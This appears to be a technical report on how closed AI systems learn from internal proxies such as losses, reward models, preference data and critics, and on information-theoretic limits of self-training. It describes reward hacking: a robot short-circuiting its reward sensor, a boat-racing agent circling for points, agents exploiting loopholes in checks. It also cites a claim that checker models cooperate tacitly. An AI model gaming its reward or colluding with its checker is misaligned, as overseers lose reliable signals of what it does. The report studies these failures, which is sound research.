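# Learning from internal proxies in a closed AI system

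## What a closed system is, and why it must learn from a proxy

In machine learning, a closed system takes in no information from outside while it learns. Most AI systems learn with outside help. A company collects text that people wrote, pays people to label or rate examples, trains a model on the result, measures how well the model does, and then trains it again to correct its faults. In a closed system, this outside help stops once learning begins, and the system has only the material it started with, the material it produces, and the signals its own parts compute.

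Closed systems are of practical interest because human text, labels and ratings are limited and expensive, whereas a model can generate practice problems and attempted answers for as long as someone pays for the computers. Developers therefore now get more of the training signal from inside the system, using programs that check answers, models that grade other models and, in some experiments, models that grade themselves. No deployed system is fully closed. The fully closed case is still worth working out first because it isolates one difficulty: the person who cares about the result can see how the system is doing but cannot give it that information.

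### Agent, observer and performance

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Tom Schaul, Google DeepMind, 2024), a position paper without experiments, gives the clearest account of the closed case. It starts from a system that changes over time but has no inputs or outputs. The system contains an agent, which also changes but does have inputs and outputs. An observer outside the system assesses the agent's performance. The simplest measure of performance is a single number that the observer can obtain in finite time, such as an average score over a set of tasks.

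Schaul calls the system and the observer together an improvement process if performance keeps rising. Whether it rises depends on the observer, since the same system can be improving for an observer who counts correct proofs while getting worse for one who wants short proofs.

Self-improvement also requires that the agent's outputs influence what it learns from later. A chess program that learns from games against itself meets this requirement, since every change in its play changes the games it learns from next. A model that works through a fixed set of textbook exercises may improve, but it does not self-improve in this sense.

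An observer can measure a closed system's performance in two ways. If the tasks of interest come up naturally, the observer can watch the agent do them. Otherwise, the observer can copy the agent and test the copy on any tasks, which Schaul calls "copy-and-probe". The original agent never sees the test questions or the score, so it learns nothing from the measurement.

### Why the feedback must be a proxy

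The observer defines the system's purpose, but because the system is closed, the observer's assessment cannot enter it. The agent still needs feedback to learn, because without a signal that marks one change as better than another, it merely modifies itself. That feedback must therefore come from inside the system, as a proxy for the observer's judgement. Schaul lists the usual candidates: losses (numbers for how far an output falls from a target), reward functions (rules that score behaviour), preference data (records of which of two outputs somebody liked better) and critics (components that evaluate what the agent does).

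A little notation makes the point harder to miss. Let θₜ be the agent's learned parameters at step t, Dₜ the data that the system has at that step, and r the proxy. Leaving chance aside, every closed learning rule has the form

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, Dₜ, r).

The observer's measure, J, does not appear on the right-hand side, so two observers with opposite measures would see the system develop in exactly the same way. Any agreement between r and J has to come from the people who set the system up, or from luck.

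*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a version of this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In the paper's model, each state s of the world has a true reward R(s), between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward C(s, R(s)), where C is a function that may distort the true reward. In the paper's example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

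Suppose the robot can rule out nothing in advance about R or C. Then for every possible world there is another in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the distortion offsets the change, so the robot observes the same numbers. It must therefore behave identically in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t over t steps, so a higher total in one means an equally lower total in the other. A policy's regret is its shortfall in true reward against the best policy for the world it is in. Everitt and colleagues use this argument to show that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. Leaving the shower to bake cakes does not help, since the reward for cakes could be the corrupted one.

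They call the result unsurprising, and it rests on the extreme assumption that any distortion is possible. Real designers know more than that about their sensors and reward functions. But the result implies, as Schaul's argument does, that somebody must supply a reason beforehand to think that the observed signal tracks the true one.

### Feedback, coverage and scale

Schaul's main claim is that an agent learning from a proxy in a closed system can master any desired capability if its feedback is informative and aligned enough, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and computing resources.

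Feedback has to agree with the observer's measure and, harder still, keep agreeing as the agent changes. A critic that ranks a weak agent's attempts correctly may have flaws that the weak agent would never find but a stronger agent finds quickly. Feedback also has to carry enough information for the agent to learn in the time available, so it cannot be too rare, too noisy or too late.

Reinforcement learning cannot correct such errors, because it takes the feedback as given. If an agent wrongly expects a high reward from a move, it tries the move, receives little and lowers its estimate. But if the error is in the reward function, so that a move the observer thinks bad earns a high reward, the agent learns to make that move more often. Everitt and colleagues cite a case from Amodei and Clark, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle a small lagoon and hit the same targets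 again and again. It scored highly but lost every race. More practice at the same game with the same scoring would not have taught it to race, because nothing it could experience counted against circling.

Coverage means that the agent's experience includes the situations the observer cares about. In a self-improving system the agent shapes its own experience, so it can become excellent in a narrow range of situations and forget the rest. The observer usually also withholds the test tasks, so the system must seek varied experience without knowing which kinds will matter. Perfect feedback would not remove this problem, because even a reward function that ranks the best behaviour above every other is useless if the agent never tries that behaviour.

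The condition of scale concerns memory, computing power and the amount of experience. Schaul sets it aside as a practical matter that growing computer power may resolve, because fairly simple reinforcement learning has repeatedly solved hard problems when run at large enough scale. This simplification is reasonable for an argument about principle, but it leaves out the difficulty of coverage, since "broad enough" experience may be more than anyone can practically generate.

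The weak point of the claim is the word "enough". The paper doesn't say how closely a proxy must follow the observer's measure, or for how long, so any failure can be blamed on feedback that was not aligned enough. Schaul was more specific about the methods available in 2024. He judged that no existing way of training language models had sufficient feedback for a closed system, and that there was not yet an established way to meet either of the two irreducible conditions, feedback and coverage.

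### A closed search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

His worked example is a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a particular function that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The observer measures only whether the system has found a proof. The agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. The system also contains a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of an argument. It has one collection of theorems and conjectures to prove, and a second, initially empty, for lemmas the agent formulates as it works. The proxy reward is +1 for each new verified proof of a statement in the first collection.

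The agent proposes proofs, the checker accepts or rejects them, and the agent learns from the rewards. It breaks hard theorems into lemmas, stores those it can prove, and learns to write lemmas it can use in more than one proof. Over time, it can prove a larger share of the collection. In the story, its verified proofs eventually settle the Riemann hypothesis, and the satisfied observer stops the system.

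Even here, the proxy differs from the measure. The agent gets the same reward for proving an easy exercise as for proving a famous conjecture, so it could collect rewards steadily for years without attempting the Riemann hypothesis. Depending on how the system defines a "new" proof, the agent might even be rewarded for trivial rewordings of an old one. But the checker ensures that false proofs are never rewarded, so if the agent does collect the reward for the Riemann hypothesis, the observer's measure changes to yes at the same moment.

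Because of that guarantee, mathematics avoids most of the difficulty, as Schaul concedes in a footnote. The checker does not learn, so it cannot drift along with the agent, and its rules stay the same however skilful the agent becomes. It also leaves little to exploit. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program, the kernel, applies fixed logical axioms, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. No such program exists for checking an essay, a piece of advice or a business plan.

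Part of the example has since come true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude (the line count is approximate). A day later the two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A checker can evidently be used to reliably verify a proof that no person could read through.

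The episode did not test a closed system, because a person directed the search. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* recounts that Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. The same article points out that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. People had already done much of that work. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the project that gave Mathlib a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's version. A closed prover would depend on the same preparation. If its designers mistyped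 the conjecture, any proof it found would be a valid proof of a different statement.

### No human labour, no new data, no independent signal

A system with a reliable proof checker inside it hardly seems cut off from correction, and some writers would not call it closed. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) distinguish between conditions that people tend to group together under the word "closed".

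"Closed" can mean that a system needs no human labour. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "closed loop" this way, for a system that generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the work it surveys falls short of this because people still audit the outcomes, even though the signal is automatic. A laboratory robot that plans experiments, runs them and reads the instruments may need no human help, but it still regularly receives new facts about the world.

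"Closed" can also mean that a system receives no new data, which is how Schaul and this report use the term. Zenil and colleagues argue that the share of machine-made data matters less than people suppose. A Go program can generate practically all the games it trains on while the rules and the winning condition stay fixed. Conversely, a large collection of real text corrects a model very little if it repeats what the model already represents.

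They worry about the absence of any independent signal of correctness. They call a training loop "epistemically closed" to the extent that its targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models. In such a loop, a rising score may mean only that the model has become more self-consistent.

| System | People work on it as it learns | New information enters as it learns | Something other than the model's own judgement decides what is correct |
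|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot trained on fresh human ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated laboratory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Go program in self-play | No | No | Yes, the rules |
| Prover in the Riemann example | No | No | Yes, the proof checker |
| Model trained on answers it grades itself | No | No | No |

So a proof checker is internal in Schaul's sense, because it runs inside the sealed system, and independent in Zenil and colleagues' sense, because no model's evaluation of the proof affects its result. These descriptions are compatible because the first is about where the signal is produced and the second is about what determines it.

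Independence is the more useful property for predicting trouble. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey of methods that use language as feedback, finds that self-correction degrades when the critic shares the blind spots of the model it criticises, and that internal feedback cannot identify information that the model lacks. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that even adding a second model as a checker does not help, because the two models tend to cooperate tacitly. That seems too strong as a general rule. The survey also cites work in which a separately trained critic improved reasoning, and a critic trained on different data can have information that the agent lacks. A second model's independence is a matter of degree, and one has to measure it.

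Engineers who build such systems for practical use make a similar division. *CARE* (2026), a design for improving customer-service agents in production, relies on a powerful outside model to propose repairs. Under its plan for closing the loop further, the agent's own model would propose them. Inspection and verification would stay external, on the grounds that they are valuable only to the extent that they are independent of the model under repair.

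### What the system keeps from its start

A closed system receives no new information from outside, but it may hold a great deal of old information. The rules of Go, the axioms in Lean's kernel, the formal statement of a conjecture, the human text on which a language model first trained and a file of recorded preferences all came from people before the system closed. Later processing cannot add to what they contain about the outside world, but the system can keep using them to correct the agent. This is why, in Schaul's account, so much depends on how the system is set up.

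Some proxies stay accurate longer than others. A rule applies to any case, so a proof checker is as accurate on the millionth proof as on the first. Recorded preferences cover only the kinds of output that people compared, and a reward model trained on them has to extrapolate to the rest. As the agent's outputs become less like those in the record, it depends more on that extrapolation.

In the corrupted-reward setting, Everitt and colleagues let the designers guarantee at the start that the reward is true in certain safe states, for instance when the robot is back in the laboratory, and that at most a fixed number of the other states are corrupt. All their positive results depend on this assumption. Even with it, they show that agents that reason about the possible corruption in the standard Bayesian way can still do almost as badly as possible. The positive results also required either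 richer data about the reward or an agent that optimises less hard.

An agent can also learn from an outside judge how to assess its own work, and continue doing so without the judge. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a model through conversations with a teacher that had information the model lacked, and taught the model to predict the teacher's comments. With the teacher removed, the model criticised and revised its own answers using only its past attempts. It improved them significantly more than it could have without that training. The self-criticism took place while the model was answering questions, over a series of attempts, so the experiment does not show whether such a critic would remain reliable under long training against it.

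### Stopping and selection let information in

In the Riemann example, the observer stops the system once it has found the proof. Strictly speaking, the observer's measure then influences the outcome, though harmlessly in this case. The agent might have become better or worse if the system had kept running, so by stopping it, the observer decides which version of the agent the world gets.

Choosing among runs has the same effect. Suppose an observer starts sixteen copies of a closed system with different random seeds, tests the sixteen agents and keeps the best. No agent learned anything from the test, but the test determined which agent was kept. A choice among N options conveys at most log₂ N bits, so choosing one of sixteen agents conveys at most four bits, and choosing a stopping point from a thousand saved versions conveys at most about ten. These small amounts add up if the observer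 uses the winner as the starting point for sixteen new copies and repeats the process. After a hundred rounds, up to 400 bits have entered the system, and the procedure has become selective breeding by the observer's measure. A researcher who watches a run fail, rewrites the reward function and starts again can let in much more information.

What outside information enters the system depends on what the chooser consults. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the choice among checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training, as a decision made with finite information. One rule always keeps the last checkpoint and needs no further data. Another gives all the checkpoints a set of new questions and favours the one that most often agrees with the majority, so it brings in new questions but no answers. A third scores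 the checkpoints against correct answers and is the only one of the three that brings in outside information about correctness.

Choosing which checkpoint to keep can bring reliable knowledge into a network even when the training objective never changes. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) trained a network to tell real events in the sky from false detections, using survey labels. The network's designers knew that some detections labelled false were real, but they trusted the labels of artificial events that they had injected into the data. They used the ordinary loss throughout training, but decided when to stop and which checkpoint to keep by how few injected events the network missed.

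The same caution applies to published results on self-training. If experimenters use true answers to pick the best checkpoint of a run, the result they report is for a system helped by an observer. A result for the closed system itself has to come from the last checkpoint, or from one that a rule inside the system would have picked.

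## Losses, reward functions, preference data and critics

Each of the four kinds of internal signal takes something different from people, and each can diverge from the observer's measure in its own way. The differences are easier to see by following one task through all four. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. They wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) that faithfully conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. The observer's measure was the researchers' own judgement of how well a summary did this.

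In one of the posts, a nervous twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first date, which is tomorrow. He and the woman will cycle to the beach. A good summary gets these facts right and reads easily. People supplied judgements during the project, so the researchers' system was not closed, but a closed system could contain any of the signals below.

### Losses

Training on a loss changes the model's parameters to bring its outputs closer to a target. For a language model, the usual target is the next token of a text that a person wrote. Let x be the post and y₁, …, y_T the tokens of a summary written by a person. The next-token cross-entropy loss is

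L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to the token that comes next in the written summary. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Each training step makes the written tokens more probable. Every target came from a person, so a closed system that keeps the file of summaries can go on learning from real human writing.

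Good prediction doesn't guarantee good performance, because the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that the person wrote. Suppose a person's summary says that a couple is "cycling" to the beach, and the model gives that word a probability of 0.6. The model could put the other 0.4 on "biking", which would be true, or on "driving", which would be false. The loss for that word is 0.51 in both cases, but a model that puts the 0.4 on "driving" will get the fact wrong four times in ten when it writes its own summaries.

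Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons why the loss misses quality. First, it does not distinguish an invented fact from a different choice of synonym. Second, the model has to assign probability to all the human examples, including the poor ones. It is still trained to reproduce the summary written by the man in the example, which calls him "terrified" and leaves out the cycling, although his post says only that he is a bit scared. Third, the model continues human text during training but continues its own text in use, so an early mistake can lead it into sentences unlike any it learned from.

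Their results fit this account. When labellers compared model summaries with human-written ones, they preferred those of a model trained only by imitation 43% of the time. They preferred those of a model a tenth of its size, trained further on human preferences, 61% of the time. A perfect imitator of the human writers would score about 50%, so better imitation alone could have closed only part of the gap between the two models.

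### Reward functions

Unlike the next-token loss, a reward function needs no example of the right output. The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the total reward from a given moment on. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines it as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the agent writes a summary, each token is one step. The only reward usually arrives at the end and γ is 1, so the return at every step equals the score of the finished summary.

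Lambert writes the basic learning step as

Δθ ∝ Ψₜ ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π_θ is the agent's policy, sₜ is the situation (the post and the tokens so far), aₜ is the token the agent chose, and Ψₜ is a number measuring how well that choice turned out. The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that token more likely. The parameters move in that direction if Ψₜ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Training on the next-token loss uses the same kind of gradient, but always to make a person's tokens more likely. With a reward function, the agent's own tokens become more or less likely according to their score. The agent can therefore surpass its human examples, but what it learns to treat as good now depends entirely on the score.

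Programmers have long scored summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures that count how much of a human-written reference summary reappears in the new one. Suppose the reference is "Tom asked Ana on a date". ROUGE can count single words or pairs of adjacent words:

| Summary to score | True? | Reference words found | Reference word pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asked Tom on a date | No | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
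| Tom invited Ana out | Yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from their imitation models. On pairs from a model trained with human feedback, which wrote better summaries, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

A full statement of intent would say that the summary must convey the post faithfully to someone who has not read it. No short program can test that, since the program would have to understand the post. Designers can code exact rules for parts of it, for example that the summary must have fewer than 48 tokens and that every number in it must also appear in the post. An agent can satisfy both rules by copying the first forty tokens of the post. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes the general problem that an agent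 can meet the literal condition of a check without doing the task. The survey adds that this is easier when the condition is written in ordinary language, because the agent can look for loopholes in the wording.

The only outside information a coded rule preserves is its designers' decision about what to count and any reference texts it uses. The rule also applies that decision to cases the designers would have decided differently had they thought of them. For a program that must pass a set of tests, the rule can come close to the designers' intent. Schaul observes that when the outputs are in language, such well-defined measures exist mostly for narrow tasks.

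### Preference data

People who cannot write down a rule for a good summary can usually say which of two summaries is better. A preference record stores the post, the summary somebody chose and the one they rejected. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each output has a score r and that the probability of a person choosing A over B is

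P(A ≻ B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a partly trained reward model gives a score of 1.2 to summary A, in which the man cycles to the beach, and 0.4 to summary B, in which he drives. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person will choose A is σ(0.8), or about 0.69. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. The loss is 0.37 if the labeller chose A and 1.17 if the labeller chose B. Training pushes the difference between the scores towards the chosen summary, in proportion to how unexpected the choice was, which is 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B. After thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best account for the recorded choices.

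Adding 5 to both scores would change nothing, because only the difference enters the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, points out that the zero level is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. A comparison between two false summaries can teach the model which is less bad, but not that both are unacceptable. If the rejected summaries are all obviously bad, the record may teach the model nothing about subtle factual errors.

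A reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and its complete answer. Once trained, it in effect stores past judgements and can use them to score new answers without further human input. The agent then learns from the score as it would from any other reward.

In the summary experiments, the stored judgements were better than ROUGE at detecting the kind of error in the table above. When the experimenters reversed the roles of the people in a human-written summary, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. Although the model had learned only from Reddit posts, it agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

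The same reward model was biased towards longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits also shortened the summary, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. If somebody improves the beach summary by cutting a needless phrase, the reward model may well give it a lower score.

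Some of the gap between score and quality comes from the judgements themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that labellers choose under time pressure, follow possibly ambiguous instructions and sometimes reward confident but wrong answers. They also want different things. Suppose 60% of labellers always choose the shorter of two accurate summaries and 40% always choose the longer. The best-fitting difference in score is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of the shorter one. This describes a mild preference for short summaries, which none of the labellers has. If most labellers chose the longer summary, the sign would reverse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference, since the result depends on whom the developers asked and how they combined the answers. Direct preference optimisation,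 which trains the agent on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

The other part of the gap comes from extrapolating beyond the record. Two reward models can fit every stored comparison equally well and still give different scores to a style of summary that nobody compared, and the record gives no way to tell which is right. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward when the agent moved away from the imitation model it started from, partly to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

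Preference data need not contain human judgements. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the labels often come from a carefully prompted language model. A reward model trained on these labels learns the language model's judgements, and people's views reach it only through what the language model learned and the instructions in its prompt.

### Critics

"Critic" has two meanings in this field. In reinforcement learning it is traditionally a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. In recent work on language models it is often another language model that reads an output and grades it.

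A value function is the expected return from a given situation:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s].

While the agent is writing a summary, V estimates the score that the finished summary will get, given the post and the tokens so far. The simplest way to train it is to wait for the final score and move every estimate towards it. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimates at each step instead, using the error

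δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and moves V(sₜ) a small way in the direction of δₜ. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, explains that this lets the system learn from incomplete sequences of experience, because it does not have to wait for the full return.

Suppose the value function's estimate is 0.7 partway through the beach summary, and falls to 0.4 when the agent adds the word "driving". The reward function has not given a score yet and γ is 1, so the error is −0.3. The value function lowers its estimate for the earlier position, and the agent can use the same error as Ψₜ to make "driving" less likely there. Both updates depend on the value function's own later estimate, so if that estimate is wrong, they are wrong too. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) calls the one-step target biased for this reason.

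The final score limits the damage. If the estimates stay fixed while the agent writes one summary, and γ is 1, the errors along the way add up to

Σₜ δₜ = G₀ − V(s₀),

because each intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value function can therefore give the credit or blame to the wrong word, but the total depends only on the actual score and the first estimate. As the agent writes more summaries, the scores gradually correct the estimates.

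This correction only makes the value function better at predicting the reward. Even a perfect value function predicts the proxy and contains no additional information about the observer's measure. In the summary experiments, the value function started with a copy of the reward model's parameters and then learned to predict that model's scores. If the reward model overrates long summaries, an accurate value function will predict a higher score whenever an unfinished summary is likely to be long.

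Lambert separates value functions from outcome reward models, although both output a number at every token. An outcome reward model learns from fixed labels to predict whether an answer will turn out correct, while a value function learns from the current agent's attempts, so its targets change as the agent changes. Process reward models learn from labels on the separate steps of an answer. A process reward model trained on summaries with each clause labelled true or false could mark "driving to the beach" as false even when the rest of the summary was good.

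A language model used as a judge needs no training on the task. Its designers write a prompt containing the criteria, the post and one or two summaries, and the model returns a score or a verdict. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt for comparing chat assistants, with instructions to consider accuracy, relevance and depth and to ignore the order and length of the answers. The judge's standards come from people, through both the text it trained on and the criteria in the prompt.

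Such a judge can compare the summary with the post and reply that the man is cycling, not driving. As Ren and colleagues point out, a written critique carries more information than a single score. The agent can revise the summary and learn to favour the revision over the original. But the critique may be plausible and wrong. A judge with vague criteria may also reward a summary for looking careful, and an agent trained on its verdicts will learn to write summaries that give that impression. Developers often set the judge to give its most probable answer every time, which makes its verdicts more repeatable but no more accurate.

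The two kinds of critic differ mainly in whether a later signal can correct them. A value function predicts the reward, so its error can be measured when the reward arrives at the end of the summary. When a judge's verdict is itself the reward, a closed system has no later signal that could reveal a mistake. If the judge shares the agent's blind spots, it may approve a false summary because it makes the same misreading.

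### Schaul's verdict on the current signals

Schaul's negative assessment of the training methods of 2024 rests on a separate objection to each signal. He called the next-token loss grounded, since its targets are real text, but said it was not well enough aligned with how people use the models and could not extrapolate beyond the training data. The summary experiments support the objection about alignment. The objection about extrapolation is fair to the loss as a signal, because it provides no feedback on text outside the training data, but a model trained with it can still write competent summaries of new posts.

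In his view, human preferences are aligned by definition, but a system that keeps asking for them is not closed. But they are aligned by definition only if the observer makes the choices in person. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which hired labellers liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon's team trained and supervised its own labellers much more closely, and they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) add in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that as models approach human ability in a field, people's judgements may no longer be informative enough to improve them. For example, someone who can't tell which of two summaries of a difficult legal ruling is correct can still choose one, and the choice will be recorded like any other.

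A stored reward model is self-contained, so it can work inside a closed system. Schaul considers it exploitable, weak on unfamiliar data and liable to become misaligned in the long run. He says much the same of general-purpose grading by AI models, especially when the outputs they grade change over time. The preference for long summaries is a small example of a flaw that an agent could exploit. In an open system, but not a closed one, developers can respond by collecting new comparisons on the agent's latest summaries and retraining the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues designed their procedure to be repeated in this way.

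## Theory: what a system can learn from its own signals

A closed system can learn about the observer's measure only from what it already contains, and information theory limits how much it can learn.

### The data-processing inequality

The ceiling comes from a theorem about mutual information, which is the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

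I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The entropy H(X) measures the uncertainty about X before Y is known, and H(X | Y) measures the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. By the data-processing inequality, if a procedure computes Z from Y with no other access to X, the mutual information I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply this to a model that writes its own training data. Let X be the outside target, Pₜ the model's parameters at round t and Qₜ the data it generates in that round. They assume that generation and training use no signal about X beyond Pₜ, and that the random numbers used in sampling have nothing to do with X. Then

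I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ, Qₜ; X) = I(Pₜ; X).

The inequality holds because the new parameters come from the old parameters and the generated data, and the equality holds because the generated data contain no information about X that the old parameters lacked. The argument applies to every round and to any method of generating or training that meets the assumption.

Suppose a model stores beliefs about yes-or-no facts that are equally likely to go either way, and its beliefs are right nine times in ten. Each belief carries about 0.53 of a possible 1 bit of information about its fact. The model writes a thousand passages about one fact, and in each passage it has a 10% chance of slipping and stating the opposite of its belief. A single passage is right 82% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. A successor that trains on all thousand can average out the slips and recover the original belief almost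 perfectly. It will then be right 90% of the time, like its predecessor, and training on more passages will not raise its accuracy further.

The assumption fails if training also draws on a stored preference file or a proof checker. The parameters can then gain information, up to what the whole system held at the start. Zenil and colleagues use this wider form of the inequality, where the limit is the learner's observations plus its fixed background information. The tighter limit from Wang and colleagues applies to a model that learns only from itself.

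### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality limits information but not computation. The rules of Go fit on a page, and they determine the result of perfect play from any position. A system that has the rules therefore has all the information it needs for strong play, but working out the best moves from them takes a very long calculation. Self-play is one way to do part of that calculation.

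Zenil and colleagues give a case simple enough to count the bits. A list of n digits contains a single 1, and all the others are 0. The whole list determines where the 1 is, which amounts to log₂ n bits. A learner with time to read only b of the digits gains, on average,

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b)

bits about the position. For a list of 1,024 digits, this comes to 5.5 bits after 512 digits and the full 10 bits by the end. The information in the list was the same throughout, but more of it became available to the learner.

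Computability theory, which concerns what programs could decide given unlimited time and memory, leads to a similar result. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) considers an agent that can rewrite its own solver, trainer and evaluator. As long as the agent gains no new resource, its solvers can decide only yes-or-no problems that were already solvable in principle with its original resources. This limit does not depend on speed, so it allows nearly every improvement an observer would notice, such as finding a good move in a second instead of a billion years.

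Information also differs from accuracy. A model that answers every yes-or-no question wrongly has complete information about the answers, and reversing its outputs would raise its accuracy from 0% to 100%. The inequality permits this, but without a signal about correctness the system has no basis for reversing its outputs, and doing so would lower the accuracy of a model that was always right to 0%.

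A closed loop therefore needs something that gives its changes a direction, and copying does not provide one. Zenil and colleagues consider a model with output distribution Q that trains a successor R on its own outputs. With unlimited samples, the expected loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ R).

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. With limited samples, the copy drifts at random and loses variety. If each generation adopts the frequencies in N samples from the previous one, the chance that two random outputs differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N per generation. With 100 samples each time, about 37% of the original variety would be left after 100 generations.

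### Sharpening

A reward gives the changes a direction. Reinforcement learning for language models commonly seeks a high reward but charges a penalty for moving away from the current policy:

maximise E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_old).

Here π_old(y) is the current probability of output y, π is the new policy, and β sets the price of moving. To find the best new policy, let Z be the sum of π_old(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and define

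π*(y) = π_old(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting r(y) = β log(Z π*(y)/π_old(y)) turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive, so the maximum is at π = π*. The best policy multiplies each old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to the majority-vote reward, which is 1 for the answer the model gives most often and 0 for any other. With β = 1, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, or about 2.72. If that answer starts with a probability of 0.60, its odds are 1.5 to 1. One update raises them to 4.08 to 1, a probability of 0.80. The table tracks the right answer to a question with two possible answers, and adds a checker for comparison.

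| Source of the reward | Right answer at start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, right answer in the majority | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Majority vote, right answer in the minority | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Checker that recognises the right answer | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

The two systems that use a majority vote would have identical internal records. The average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.97 in both systems, although one is becoming reliably right and the other reliably wrong.

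He and colleagues prove that repeated training of this kind ends with all the probability on the initial majority answer. Their theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. The probability then approaches 1 geometrically, at a rate of e^(−1/β). Outputs that lead to the majority answer keep their original proportions to one another, so the training does not favour better reasoning over worse reasoning that reaches the same answer.

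The first assumption needs a large enough sample. If the model gives one of two answers 60% of the time and votes with only five samples, the other answer wins the first vote in about 32% of cases, and training may then move towards it. The second assumption seems too weak for the stated rate. A probability that started at 0.60 and rose by 0.05, then by half as much at each further step, would keep rising but never pass 0.70. The geometric rate fits the full update to π*, but actual training takes one gradient step per round, which, as He and colleagues point out, moves only part of the way.

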